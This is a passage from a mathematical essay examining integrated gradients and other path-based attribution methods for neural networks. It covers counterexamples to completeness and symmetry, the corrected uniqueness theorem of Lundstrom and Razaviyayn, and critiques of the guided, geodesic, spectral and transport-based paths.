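Non-monotone paths are also worth considering when researchers want to credit a network's internal neurons instead of its inputs. As the input moves along the straight line, each neuron's value traces its own path, and an established method called conductance integrates gradients along that path. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this path may not be monotone.

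For example, many networks use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function $\max(z,0)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}\big(2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)\big)$ rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0 (own calculation). The straight line in the input produces this rise and fall without anyone choosing it.

### When completeness fails

Friedman requires continuous derivatives, which excludes functions with a kink, such as ReLU at 0. To cover ReLU networks, Sundararajan and colleagues claim completeness for functions that are "differentiable almost everywhere". They specify in a footnote that the function must be continuous and that its partial derivatives may be discontinuous only on a set of measure zero. This condition does not guarantee completeness, even for functions of one variable.

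Lerma and Lucas give Cantor's staircase as a counterexample. This function rises continuously from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. It has the constant value $\tfrac12$ on the middle third of the interval, $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$ on the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, and so on without end. The flat stretches have total length

$$\tfrac13+\tfrac29+\tfrac4{27}+\dots=1,$$

so the derivative is 0 at almost every point. Integrated gradients therefore gives the only variable a credit of 0, although the output has risen by 1.

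The staircase does this by becoming steeper without limit. After $k$ stages, it rises by $2^{-k}$ over each remaining piece of length $3^{-k}$, so its average slope there is $(3/2)^k$ (own calculation). Lerma and Lucas exclude such functions by requiring Lipschitz continuity, which bounds the slope. They also require the function to be differentiable at almost every point *of the path*. Under these two assumptions, the output along a smooth path is a Lipschitz function of time. Its total change is then the integral of its rate of change, and the chain rule divides that rate among the variables.

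The second assumption does not follow from the first. A Lipschitz function of two variables is differentiable at almost every point of the plane (Rademacher's theorem), but a curve has zero area, so a path can run entirely through points where the function is not differentiable. Lundstrom and colleagues need a similar condition to extend their theorem on mixtures to networks with kinks, namely that almost every path in the mixture touches the kinks only for a set of times of measure zero.

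### The maximum of two equal variables

The function $\max(x_1,x_2)$ violates the second assumption on the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, where it has no partial derivatives. At any point on this line, increasing either variable alone raises the maximum by the same amount, but decreasing either variable alone has no effect.

The symmetry axiom causes this problem because it requires a monotone path between these endpoints to stay on the diagonal, where the maximum has its kink. Curved paths avoid the kink but violate the axiom. Along $(t,t^2)$, $x_1$ is always the larger variable and gets all the credit, and along $(t^2,t)$ it gets none.

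A curve that crosses the diagonal at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ can give each variable exactly half the credit for $\max(x_1,x_2)$. But if the function is capped at $\tfrac12$, giving $\min\big(\max(x_1,x_2),\tfrac12\big)$, the variable that was larger before the crossing gets all the credit (own calculation).

Software rarely reports that a derivative does not exist, and instead returns a value fixed by convention. In the machine-learning library JAX, the derivative of ReLU at 0 is 0, according to the documentation. This convention determines the attributions for the maximum.

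Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that $\max(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2$. On the diagonal, the ReLU's input is always 0. If its derivative there is set to 0, the computed gradient is $(0,1)$ at every point on the diagonal, and integrated gradients returns $(0,1)$. Writing the maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)+x_1$ instead would give $(1,0)$. If the library set the derivative at 0 to $s$, the two programs would return $(s,1-s)$ and $(1-s,s)$, which agree only when $s=\tfrac12$ (own calculation).

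So integrated gradients, as software computes it, can break two of the axioms meant to single it out. The variables are symmetric and have equal values but get unequal credit, which violates the symmetry axiom. Two programs that compute the same function also give different attributions, which violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues rejected DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation for violating implementation invariance.

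Their recommended check, that the attributions add up to the change in output, does not detect the problem, because both $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ add up to 1. More generally, while a ReLU's input stays at exactly 0 along a path, the changes in the variables cancel out in that input, so the credits that pass through the ReLU add up to 0 whatever derivative the software uses (own calculation).

Smoothing the kink restores equal credit. The softplus function $\ln(1+e^{\alpha z})/\alpha$ approximates ReLU smoothly, and more accurately as $\alpha$ grows. Its slope at 0 is $\tfrac12$ for every $\alpha$, so both versions of the maximum give $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ (own calculation). One could define the attribution this way. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that attributions for softplus networks converge to those for the original network, but only when almost all of the straight line lies where the original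 has a gradient, so their result does not cover the maximum on the diagonal.

The softplus version is still sensitive near a tie. For the input $(1,0.99)$, the exact maximum gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the softplus version gives $x_1$ about 0.51 when $\alpha=10$ and about 0.93 when $\alpha=1000$ (own calculation). Lundstrom and colleagues demonstrate the underlying jump with the function $|x_1-x_2|$. The credits to $x_1$ differ by 2 between two inputs on opposite sides of the diagonal, however close those inputs are. They also prove that such jumps cannot occur when the function's gradient is Lipschitz continuous.

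Exact ties can occur in many image networks, which apply the same filter at every position and then keep the largest value in each small neighbourhood. In a uniformly coloured part of the image, the filter gives neighbouring positions equal values. If the baseline is black, these values stay equal along the whole straight line, and the attributions depend on how the software breaks ties (own calculation).

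Floating-point arithmetic also produces exact zeros. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021) tested different values for ReLU's derivative at 0 on several image networks. At the usual 32-bit precision, the choice changed the computed gradients considerably in about half of the cases, although in theory it should hardly matter. This shows that real networks reach the kink at 0, but not how often integrated gradients would change, because the study looked at the gradients used in training.

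### Functions for which the path does not matter

For one class of functions, all these complications disappear. Suppose that $F$ is a sum of smooth one-variable terms, $F=f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_n(x_n)$. The path formula then gives

$$A_i=\int_0^1 f_i'\big(\gamma_i(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt=f_i(x_i)-f_i(x_i')$$

for every path. For $F=3x_1+x_2^2$, between $(0,0)$ and $(1,2)$, the credits are 3 and 4 on the straight line, on a staircase and on a path that doubles back many times.

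The axioms alone imply the same result, even for methods that use no path. Dummy allows only $x_i$ to get credit for the term $f_i(x_i)$, completeness makes that credit equal the whole change in the term, and linearity lets us add the credits across terms. Lundstrom and colleagues use this argument for linear functions, and it also works for any one-variable terms (own calculation).

The path matters for any smooth function that is not a sum of one-variable functions on the box between baseline and input. For such a function, some pair of variables has a non-zero mixed derivative at a point inside the box. Two monotone paths that pass that point on different sides, and otherwise coincide, give different credits by the area formula (own calculation). The choice of path therefore affects only how credit for interactions between variables is shared.

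Whether the choice of path affects the credits can depend on which output we explain. A logistic regression first computes a score such as $x_1+x_2$ and converts it into a probability. Every path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ gives each variable a credit of 1 for the score. For the probability, the straight line and a staircase give different credits, as in the earlier logistic example.

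## Adding invariance to units, 2023 to 2025

The symmetry axiom allows a monotone path to curve wherever two variables have different values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn ruled out these curves by adding a second axiom, *affine scale invariance*, which requires that attributions not depend on a variable's units or zero point. They proved that integrated gradients is the only monotone path method that satisfies both axioms. The theorem covers analytic functions (those that a power series describes near every point) and networks with ReLU and max layers, wherever integrated gradients is defined.

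### The second axiom

An affine change of one variable replaces $x_i$ with $cx_i+d$, where $c$ is not zero. Call this change $T$. A model that accepts the new units has to convert them back before it applies $F$, so it computes $F\circ T^{-1}$. The axiom requires that

$$A(x,x',F)=A\big(T(x),\,T(x'),\,F\circ T^{-1}\big).$$

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of a model that takes a temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. If someone enters degrees Celsius and adds a conversion step, the attributions should stay the same. Suppose the temperature is 50°F in the baseline and 86°F in the input, a rise of 36 Fahrenheit degrees or 20 Celsius degrees. The output responds 1.8 times as strongly to a Celsius degree as to a Fahrenheit degree, which exactly offsets the smaller number of degrees. A straight line also stays straight after the conversion, so integrated gradients satisfies the axiom (own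 calculation).

The axiom comes from cost sharing, and Lundstrom and colleagues trace its definition to Friedman and Moulin. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* had already applied it to machine learning, also with a temperature example. Lundstrom and colleagues note that *Attribution in Scale and Space* misprints the definition, with $T$ where $T^{-1}$ belongs. No method that satisfies completeness could also satisfy the misprinted version. For $F(x)=x$ with baseline 0 and $T(x)=2x$, it would require credits of $x$ and $4x$ to be equal (own calculation).

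### From one pair of endpoints to all of them

The proof starts with the baseline $(0,\dots,0)$ and the input $(1,\dots,1)$. At each point, all variables have the same value, so symmetry forces a monotone path between them to have the form $(s(t),\dots,s(t))$, where $s$ rises from 0 to 1.

Now take any other pair in which every variable changes. The affine change

$$T_i(y)=\frac{y_i-x_i'}{x_i-x_i'}$$

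sends the baseline to all zeros and the input to all ones. By the second axiom, the attributions must equal those for $F\circ T^{-1}$ along the path just found. The chain rule then gives

$$A_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+s(t)(x-x')\big)\,(x_i-x_i')\,s'(t)\,dt=\mathrm{IG}_i .$$

This also covers $\min(x_1,x_2)$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,3)$. Rescaling $x_2$ moves the second endpoint to $(1,1)$ but makes the function asymmetric. The asymmetry no longer matters, because other functions have already determined the path between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$.

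A variable with equal baseline and input values needs separate treatment, because no affine change can send two equal numbers to 0 and 1. Suppose the baseline is $(0,0,5)$ and the input is $(1,3,5)$. Dividing $x_2$ by 3 and subtracting 5 from $x_3$ gives the endpoints $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$. On a monotone path, the third variable stays at 0 and gets no credit. The first two variables now have the same endpoints, so they move together, and undoing the scaling and shift gives the straight line $(s,3s,5)$. If only one variable differs between the baseline and the input, there is no pair to compare, but that variable gets credit for the whole change in output by completeness.

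In Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's geometric description, the second axiom makes every path a stretched copy of one base path. More exactly, there is one base path for each set of variables that change, because no change of units turns $(1,1,0)$ into $(1,1,1)$. Symmetry then makes all these base paths straight.

### Corrections between the two versions

The theorem first appeared in a June 2023 preprint by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn. The preprint's proof has three faults, none of which are in the version published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in May 2025.

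The proof's first fault is that it uses times as thresholds for coordinates. The preprint's test function changes only while $x_1x_2$ lies between $t_a^2$ and $t_b^2$, where $t_a$ and $t_b$ are the times at which the two coordinates separate and meet again. For example, a path could follow the diagonal to $(\tfrac34,\tfrac34)$ by time $\tfrac14$, turn a corner at $(\tfrac78,\tfrac34)$, reach $(\tfrac78,\tfrac78)$ at time $\tfrac12$ and then follow the diagonal to $(1,1)$. Here $t_a=\tfrac14$ and $t_b=\tfrac12$, so the test function changes only while the product is between $\tfrac1{16}$ and $\tfrac14$, when the path is still on the diagonal. Both variables therefore get the same credit, $-\tfrac3{32}$, and the proof fails to detect the detour (own calculation).

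The journal version uses the coordinate values at those times, here $\tfrac34$ and $\tfrac78$. For its test function, $x_1$ gets a credit of $\tfrac6{64}$ and $x_2$ gets $\tfrac7{64}$. The capped product that repaired Lerma and Lucas's proof also gives unequal credits, 0 and $\tfrac1{64}$ (own calculation).

The preprint also sets the speed of both coordinates to 1. This contradicts the proof's assumption that the coordinates separate, because two coordinates that start together and always move at the same speed stay together. The journal version keeps the speeds as variables, and its inequalities hold even if a coordinate pauses. Its theorem therefore covers staircase paths, which the theorem in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* excludes by requiring strict monotonicity.

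The preprint claims that, for any baseline and input, a change of units can turn the baseline into all zeros and the input into all ones. The journal version limits this claim to pairs that differ in every variable, and separately handles variables that have the same value in both.

The journal proof still contains a small error. It shows that two coordinates are equal at every moment, but this does not establish the stated conclusion that both equal $t$, since both could equal $t^2$. The error is harmless because the speed along a path does not affect the attributions.

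The model's domain causes a more serious difficulty (own calculation). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define models on a box and apply the second axiom only when the rescaled points also lie in the box. If every variable ranges from 10 to 40, the box contains neither the all-zeros point nor the all-ones point, but the proof still works with 10 and 40 in place of 0 and 1. If one variable ranges from 0 to 1 and another from 10 to 20, however, swapping their values gives a point outside the box. No function then counts as symmetric in the two, so the symmetry axiom imposes nothing. The stretched copies of $(t,t^2)$ satisfy both axioms there, so the theorem as printed is false for such a box. It holds if models are defined for all real inputs, or if all variables have the same range.

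### Why each condition is necessary

The theorem assumes unit invariance, symmetry, monotone paths and a single path for each pair of endpoints. If any one is dropped, another method satisfies the remaining three. The table gives an example for each case (own calculation).

| Condition dropped | Method that satisfies the others | Test case | Its credits | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit invariance | Serial path | Floor area, with sides in metres and centimetres | $(0.005,\,0.995)$ | $(0.5,\,0.5)$ |
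| Symmetry | Staircase that always changes $x_1$ first | $x_1x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ |
| Monotone paths | Both staircases, with a return along the diagonal | $x_1^2x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ | $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$ | $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$ |
| A single path | Shapley value | $x_1^2x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ | $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ | $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$ |

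In the first row, a floor measures one metre by one metre, and the baseline is zero. With both sides in metres, the serial path gives each side half of the area. If the second side is in centimetres, the input becomes $(1,100)$ and the function becomes $y_1y_2/100$. On the serial path, the first side then stops at 1 while the second still has to increase by 99. The power path is even more sensitive to the change and gives the first side only about 0.0001.

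The staircase in the second row is invariant to units because its credits depend only on the function's values at corners of the box between baseline and input. Changing units changes the corners' coordinates but not the function's values there. The method in the third row uses the symmetric path that doubles back, stretched to fit each pair of endpoints. Only the monotonicity condition excludes this method.

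*Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) lists symmetry and affine scale invariance among the properties of both the Shapley value and integrated gradients. The two lists differ only in that the Shapley value has demand monotonicity where integrated gradients has *proportionality*. Proportionality means that, with a zero baseline, if the function depends only on the sum of the variables, credits are proportional to the input values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove a separate theorem that uses proportionality instead of symmetry. It shows that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies proportionality, linearity, completeness, unit invariance and non-decreasing positivity, and it doesn't assume that the method uses a path. They admit that proportionality looks more sensible in cost sharing than in machine learning.

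They use a single path for computational efficiency, which is a strong reason not to average over $n!$ staircases but a weak reason not to average over a few paths. For two variables, averaging the attributions from the paths $(t,t^2)$ and $(t^2,t)$, stretched to fit each pair of endpoints, satisfies both axioms and takes twice as much computation as integrated gradients. For $x_1^2x_2$, this average gives $(0.65,0.35)$ (own calculation).

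The theorem also needs invariance to changes of units that reverse a variable's direction, which the definition includes because $c$ may be negative. Conversions with positive $c$, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius or metres to feet, are not enough. A counterexample is the method that first moves all the rising variables in proportion and then all the falling ones. It is monotone, and it satisfies symmetry because matching variables have the same direction and so move together. It is also invariant to conversions with positive $c$, because they preserve every direction. Yet for $x_1x_2$ from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$ it gives $(1,-1)$, while the straight line gives $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ (own calculation). Ruling it out requires invariance to a change such as recording depth instead of altitude. With a black baseline this method is the same as the straight line, because no pixel can get darker.

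### Pixels share a unit

Symmetry alone forces the straight line only when all the changing variables match. Otherwise the argument also needs unit invariance, so the case for a unique path depends heavily on whether unit invariance is reasonable.

Requiring invariance when each variable's units change separately is reasonable for a model that combines, say, temperature and air pressure. The choice of temperature scale is a convention, and an explanation that depended on it would be hard to defend. In a greyscale image, however, all pixels share the same units, so converting brightness from a 0–255 scale to a 0–1 scale changes every pixel in the same way. The natural requirement for a greyscale image model is therefore invariance when the *same* $c$ and $d$ apply to every variable.

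The serial and power paths both meet this weaker requirement (own calculation). Doubling every change doubles the distance to each corner of the serial path. In the power path, it multiplies every exponent by four, which changes the speed along the curve but not the curve itself. Shifting all values affects neither path, since both depend only on the changes. For a greyscale image model, several paths therefore still satisfy both symmetry and invariance to ordinary changes of units.

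Adding one variable with its own unit would again make the straight line the only path that qualifies. Suppose two pixels rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 2, and a temperature also rises from 0. The temperature ends at 1 on one scale, matching the first pixel, and at 2 on another, matching the second. Symmetry then requires the temperature to rise in proportion to each pixel, so the pixels must also rise in proportion to each other, and the path is straight (own calculation). But a function that is symmetric in a pixel and a temperature is symmetric on only one temperature scale, and that coincidence seems a poor reason to divide credit between pixels in a particular way.

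The main weakness of pairing the two axioms is that the theorem needs both for the same variables. Symmetry is easiest to justify for variables that share a unit, while separate rescaling is easiest to justify for variables with different units. One could reply that an attribution method receives only numbers, without their units, so converting units should never change its attributions. That is a sensible requirement for general-purpose software, but it doesn't show that the serial path gives pixels unfair credit.

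It is also unclear why invariance should stop at affine changes. The volume of a box with a square base is its height times the square of the base's side. If height and side both go from 0 to 1, the straight line credits the height with $\tfrac13$ and the side with $\tfrac23$. If the model instead takes the base's area, which also goes from 0 to 1, the volume is height times area, and each variable gets $\tfrac12$. No monotone path method that preserves symmetry can avoid this, because symmetry requires the straight line in both versions. The Shapley value gives each variable $\tfrac12$ either way, since it uses only the function's values at the corners (own calculation). This is a reason to prefer the Shapley value to integrated gradients if explanations should not depend on how the inputs are recorded.

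*Interpretability*, a forum post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, deals with a network's hidden layers and replaces symmetry with consistency under coordinate changes. If one rotates the axes so that a layer's activation vector lies along a single axis, that axis must get all the credit. The post only sketches a proof that the straight line is the only path that meets this condition, and the sketch uses Friedman's theorem without the extra axiom that networks require.

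## Later path methods and how the claim is cited

If Theorem 1 were true, every path method that doesn't use the straight line would sometimes give symmetric inputs unequal credit. Researchers have used other paths anyway, mostly because integrated gradients tends to be noisy on images, giving credit to pixels unrelated to the predicted object. One of their methods still gives symmetric inputs equal credit by letting the path depend on the model. Others don't, or have a proof of symmetry that doesn't cover every case.

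### A path that depends on the model

*Guided Integrated Gradients* traces the noise to places where the model's gradient is large but points away from the direction of travel. Ideally, the path would minimise the total size of all contributions,

$$\sum_{i}\int_0^1\Big|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\Big|\,dt .$$

Finding that path would require knowing the gradient everywhere, so the method uses a greedy rule instead. At each point, it moves only the variables with the smallest absolute partial derivatives among those that have not yet reached their input values. In practice, each step moves the 10% of pixels with the smallest derivatives. Pixels only move towards their input values, so the path is monotone.

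The paper's proof that this method preserves symmetry has three steps:

1. When two symmetric variables have equal values, their partial derivatives are equal.
2. The rule therefore moves both or neither, and at the same speed, because they have the same distance to cover.
3. They start equal and have equal speeds whenever they are equal, so they stay equal and get equal credit.

The last step does not follow for continuous paths in general. For example, the coordinates $t$ and $t+t^2(1-t)^2$ start and end equal, and have equal speeds whenever they are equal, but they differ in between. The argument does work for the algorithm, because it moves in finite steps. If two variables are equal before a step, they are equal after it, so they stay equal to the end (own calculation).

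A small change in the baseline can break this equality. For $F=x_1x_2$ the partial derivatives are $x_2$ and $x_1$, so the larger variable has the smaller derivative and the rule keeps raising it. From $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the rule gives credits of $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. From the baseline $(0.001,0)$ it raises $x_1$ all the way first and gives $(0,1)$, and from $(0,0.001)$ it gives $(1,0)$. The straight line gives about half to each variable in all three cases (own calculation).

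### Why the theorem does not apply

Guided integrated gradients gives equal credit for every symmetric function, as the axiom requires, but it uses a different path for each function. The paper's result is therefore stronger than its remark that other paths may give equal credit for a *given* function.

The 2017 definition does not allow the path to depend on the function, and the uniqueness proofs rely on this restriction. Without it, the proofs' test function gets a new path, and the test no longer works. The repaired theorem of 2025 does not apply to methods with function-dependent paths either.

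Symmetry constrains adaptive methods very little. For example, a method could use the straight line for any model with at least one pair of symmetric variables and a staircase for all other models. This method would satisfy the axiom for every function (own calculation), but in practice it would nearly always use the staircase, because trained image networks rarely treat two pixels as exactly interchangeable.

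Guided integrated gradients still satisfies completeness, dummy and implementation invariance. The paper leaves additivity, which is part of linearity, for further study. A small example with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$ shows that additivity fails (own calculation).

| Function | Partial derivatives | Variable that moves first | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F=x_1x_2+x_1$ | $1+x_2,\;x_1$ | $x_2$ | $(2,0)$ |
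| $G=2x_2$ | $0,\;2$ | $x_1$ | $(0,2)$ |
| $F+G$ | $1+x_2,\;2+x_1$ | $x_1$ | $(1,3)$ |

Linearity requires $(2,2)$ for the sum. Adding a term that contains only $x_2$ halved $x_1$'s credit, because the new term changed the order in which the variables move. For the same reason, you can't get the attributions for an average of two networks by averaging their attributions.

The method also depends on the units of the inputs, because partial derivatives do. If we measure $x_2$ in units one tenth as large, its derivative in $F+G$ falls to at most 0.3, so $x_2$ moves first and the credits become $(2,2)$ (own calculation).

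### The path of least resistance

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, also let the path depend on the model. Their method, Geodesic Integrated Gradients, measures the length of a small step by how much the output changes, and follows a shortest path, or geodesic. For a model with one output, the length of a path is

$$L(\gamma)=\int_0^1\big|\nabla F(\gamma(t))\cdot\gamma'(t)\big|\,dt ,$$

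which is the total amount by which the output rises and falls along the way.

They motivate it with a classifier that separates two crescents of points in the plane. The trained model is almost flat except at the boundary between the crescents, so points deep inside one crescent have nearly the same output. Yet integrated gradients gives some of these points very different credits, because their straight lines run mostly through the steep boundary. It can give one coordinate a large positive credit and the other a large negative one, and still satisfy completeness because the two cancel.

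To prevent this, Salek and Enguehard propose an axiom called *no-cancellation completeness*, which requires the absolute credits to add up to the absolute change in output:

$$\sum_i|A_i|=|F(x)-F(x')| .$$

They claim that a path satisfies the axiom if and only if it is the geodesic, and therefore that theirs is the only path-based method that satisfies it. This uniqueness claim is also false as stated (own calculation). For $F=2x_1-x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, every path gives the credits $(2,-1)$. The absolute values of these credits add up to 3, but the output changes by 1, so no path satisfies the axiom. This includes the straight line, which is a shortest path here because the output rises steadily along it. The proof assumes that a geodesic always runs parallel to the gradient, but a path parallel to $(2,-1)$ that starts at $(0,0)$ never reaches $(1,1)$.

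In other cases, many paths can satisfy the axiom. For $F=x_1x_2$ between the same points, the output rises from 0 to 1 without falling along every monotone path, so all monotone paths have length 1. The straight line gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and the curve $(t,t^2)$ gives $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$. Both are geodesics and satisfy the axiom (own calculation). Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that geodesics are not unique where the gradient is zero, but in this example the gradient is zero only at the starting point. They suggest adding a small multiple of ordinary distance to the length, which would break such ties.

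They argue that the geodesic satisfies symmetry because it treats symmetric variables alike, so two coordinates that start equal stay equal. This is true when there is only one shortest path. Swapping two symmetric variables doesn't change any lengths, so it turns a shortest path into a shortest path, and if there is only one, the swap must leave it unchanged.

The argument can fail when there is more than one shortest path. Suppose $F$ is $x_1x_2$ plus a tall, narrow peak centred on $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. $F$ is still symmetric, but the diagonal crosses the peak, so a shortest path has to go round it. One such path goes through the point $(\tfrac34,\tfrac14)$ in two straight segments and gives the inputs credits of $(\tfrac14,\tfrac34)$. Its mirror image gives them credits of $(\tfrac34,\tfrac14)$. A method that picks either path gives symmetric inputs unequal credit, although averaging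 the two would make the credit equal (own calculation).

Finding true geodesics for images takes too much computation. The practical version starts with the straight line and searches for a nearby path that avoids steep regions. The printed objective subtracts the penalty for steepness, so minimising it as written would favour paths through steep regions. Salek and Enguehard describe the resulting paths as heuristic approximations, to which their theorem applies only approximately.

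### Coarse structure before fine detail

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, choose the path from the image alone. They treat the difference between input and baseline as a matrix $\Delta$ of pixel values and apply the singular value decomposition. This writes $\Delta$ as a sum of simple patterns $\sigma_ku_kv_k^{\top}$, in which the column $u_k$ and the row $v_k^{\top}$ set the shape and the number $\sigma_k$ sets the strength. The path brings in the strongest patterns first:

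$$\gamma(t)=x'+\sum_k\phi_k(t)\,\sigma_ku_kv_k^{\top}.$$

Each $\phi_k$ rises from 0 to 1 over its own interval of the path, and the intervals for weaker patterns start later. In natural photographs, the strong patterns tend to contain large shapes and the weak ones texture and noise. Kim and colleagues argue that the straight line introduces the noise too early, when it can cause erratic gradients. A parameter sets how much the intervals overlap. Kim and colleagues set it to 0.4, and at 1 the path becomes the straight line.

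This path does not depend on the model, so the method is a path method in the 2017 sense, and we can ask whether it satisfies the symmetry axiom. Kim and colleagues say that it preserves the symmetry of input features, but they prove a different property. They show that if rotating or reflecting the whole image never changes the model's output, then rotating or reflecting the image rotates or reflects its attributions in the same way. The 2017 axiom concerns swapping two individual variables.

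A two-by-two image shows the difference (own calculation). Let the baseline be black, and let three pixels be white and one black. The decomposition is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}1.17&0.72\\0.72&0.45\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-0.17&0.28\\0.28&-0.45\end{pmatrix}.$$

The spectral path adds almost all of the left-hand pattern before it starts adding the other one. The top two pixels both go from 0 in the baseline to 1 in the input, but the left one overshoots to about 1.16 while the right one is still at about 0.74. If the model multiplies these two pixels together, they are symmetric. The straight line then gives each $\tfrac12$, but the spectral path gives about 0.28 to the left pixel and 0.72 to the right one, so spectral integrated gradients breaks the symmetry axiom.

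The path is not monotone either. The bottom-right pixel is black in both the baseline and the input, but along the path it brightens to about 0.41 and then darkens again. If the model multiplies the top-left and bottom-right pixels, the output is 0 at both ends, but the top-left pixel gets a credit of about 0.22 and the bottom-right pixel about −0.22. This violates non-decreasing positivity, the axiom that Lundstrom and colleagues added to repair Proposition 2.

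Kim and colleagues write that changing only the path "preserves IG's full axiomatic guarantees". This is true of the four axioms that all path methods share, but not of symmetry.

### Paths from optimal transport

In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) separate the question of how to divide credit along a given path from the question of which path to use. The 2017 argument combines the two.

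They prove that the usual path integral is the only rule for dividing credit that satisfies certain axioms, which do not include symmetry. The main assumption is that the credit to variable $i$ depends only on its own contributions along the path, $\tfrac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\gamma_i'$. Suppose another function has the same contributions from variable $i$ and none from any other variable. The dummy axiom gives the other variables no credit for that function, so completeness gives variable $i$ the whole change in output, which is the integral of its contributions. Variable $i$ must get the same credit for the original function because its contributions are the same. The proof requires such a function to exist, but it may not exist if the path crosses itself.

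This theorem avoids the difficulties of Proposition 2 because it takes a path as given, whereas the 2017 paper tried to derive path methods from the axioms. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer a straight path.

Zhang and colleagues choose the path by starting with a distribution of reference points, such as random noise, instead of a single baseline. They move this distribution onto the distribution of real data in the way that minimizes total squared speed. By a result from optimal transport theory, this pairs each input with its own reference point. In the ideal case, the path between the two is a straight line, so the method is integrated gradients with a baseline that depends on the input. In practice, they learn an approximation with a generative model.

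The path is therefore a straight line again, but for a reason unrelated to symmetry, and equal inputs can still get unequal credit. Suppose two variables are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, with standard deviations of 2 and 1 in the data and 1 each in the reference distribution. Optimal transport then pairs the input $(1,1)$ with the reference point $(\tfrac12,1)$. For $x_1x_2$, $x_1$ gets credit for the whole $\tfrac12$ increase in output because $x_2$ doesn't change (own calculation). The symmetry axiom permits this because the two variables have different baseline values. If swapping the variables left both distributions unchanged, equal inputs would have equal reference values, and symmetric variables would get equal credit.

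### A test against the straight line

Researchers compare these methods mainly by experiment. Kim and colleagues rank pixels by their attributions, then insert them into an image in that order and measure how quickly the classifier's confidence rises. They also delete pixels in the same order and measure how quickly it falls. Their score is the insertion result minus the deletion result, so higher is better. On three image collections with three networks each, the spectral path scores higher than the straight line in all nine cases, by 0.005 to 0.19.

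They also repeated the test with different baselines, using 500 images from the ImageNet collection and the network ResNet18:

| Path | Black baseline | Mean-colour baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

With a black baseline, the spectral path scores more than twice as high as the straight line, a lead of 0.189. With a blurred copy of the image as the baseline, the lead is only 0.010. Most of the straight line's disadvantage in this test therefore comes from combining it with a black baseline. The spectral path's scores vary little, which Kim and colleagues take as evidence that their method is robust to the choice of baseline.

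Other tests rank the methods differently. Salek and Enguehard masked the highest-ranked pixels in 100 photographs and measured the drop in the predicted probability. Their geodesic method scored 0.27, the straight line 0.21 and the guided path 0.20, and they report no confidence intervals. The geodesic method took about 14 minutes per image, compared with one second for the straight line. In the tests in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, the guided path located objects in ordinary photographs better than the straight line did. On 165 retinal images it did much worse, scoring 0.619 against the straight line's 0.833. When the researchers forced the guided path to return to the straight line at 20 points, its score rose to 0.863.

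Results like these can show which path ranks pixels more usefully for a particular network, baseline and task. They can't show whether the straight line is unique, because that depends on which paths satisfy the axioms. The spectral path, for example, scores well but breaks the symmetry axiom, and a curved path that scores badly can still satisfy every axiom.

### How these papers describe the theorem

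*Guided Integrated Gradients* (June 2021) accepts the uniqueness of integrated gradients as established. Kim and colleagues do not use the theorem to justify either the straight line or their own path. They write that the standard axioms of integrated gradients "constrain the attribution rule rather than the path". This overlooks symmetry, which constrains the path when variables match.

In the February 2026 version of their paper, Salek and Enguehard write that Sundararajan and colleagues showed integrated gradients to be "the only path-based attribution method that satisfies symmetry for any function". By then, Lerma and Lucas's counterexample was almost five years old, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* had published Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's corrected theorem nine months earlier. This single case doesn't show how often other researchers repeat the claim.

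Salek and Enguehard add the qualification from *Guided Integrated Gradients* that other paths may satisfy symmetry for a *specific* function. This does not correct the error, because the serial path from cost sharing satisfies symmetry for *every* smooth function.
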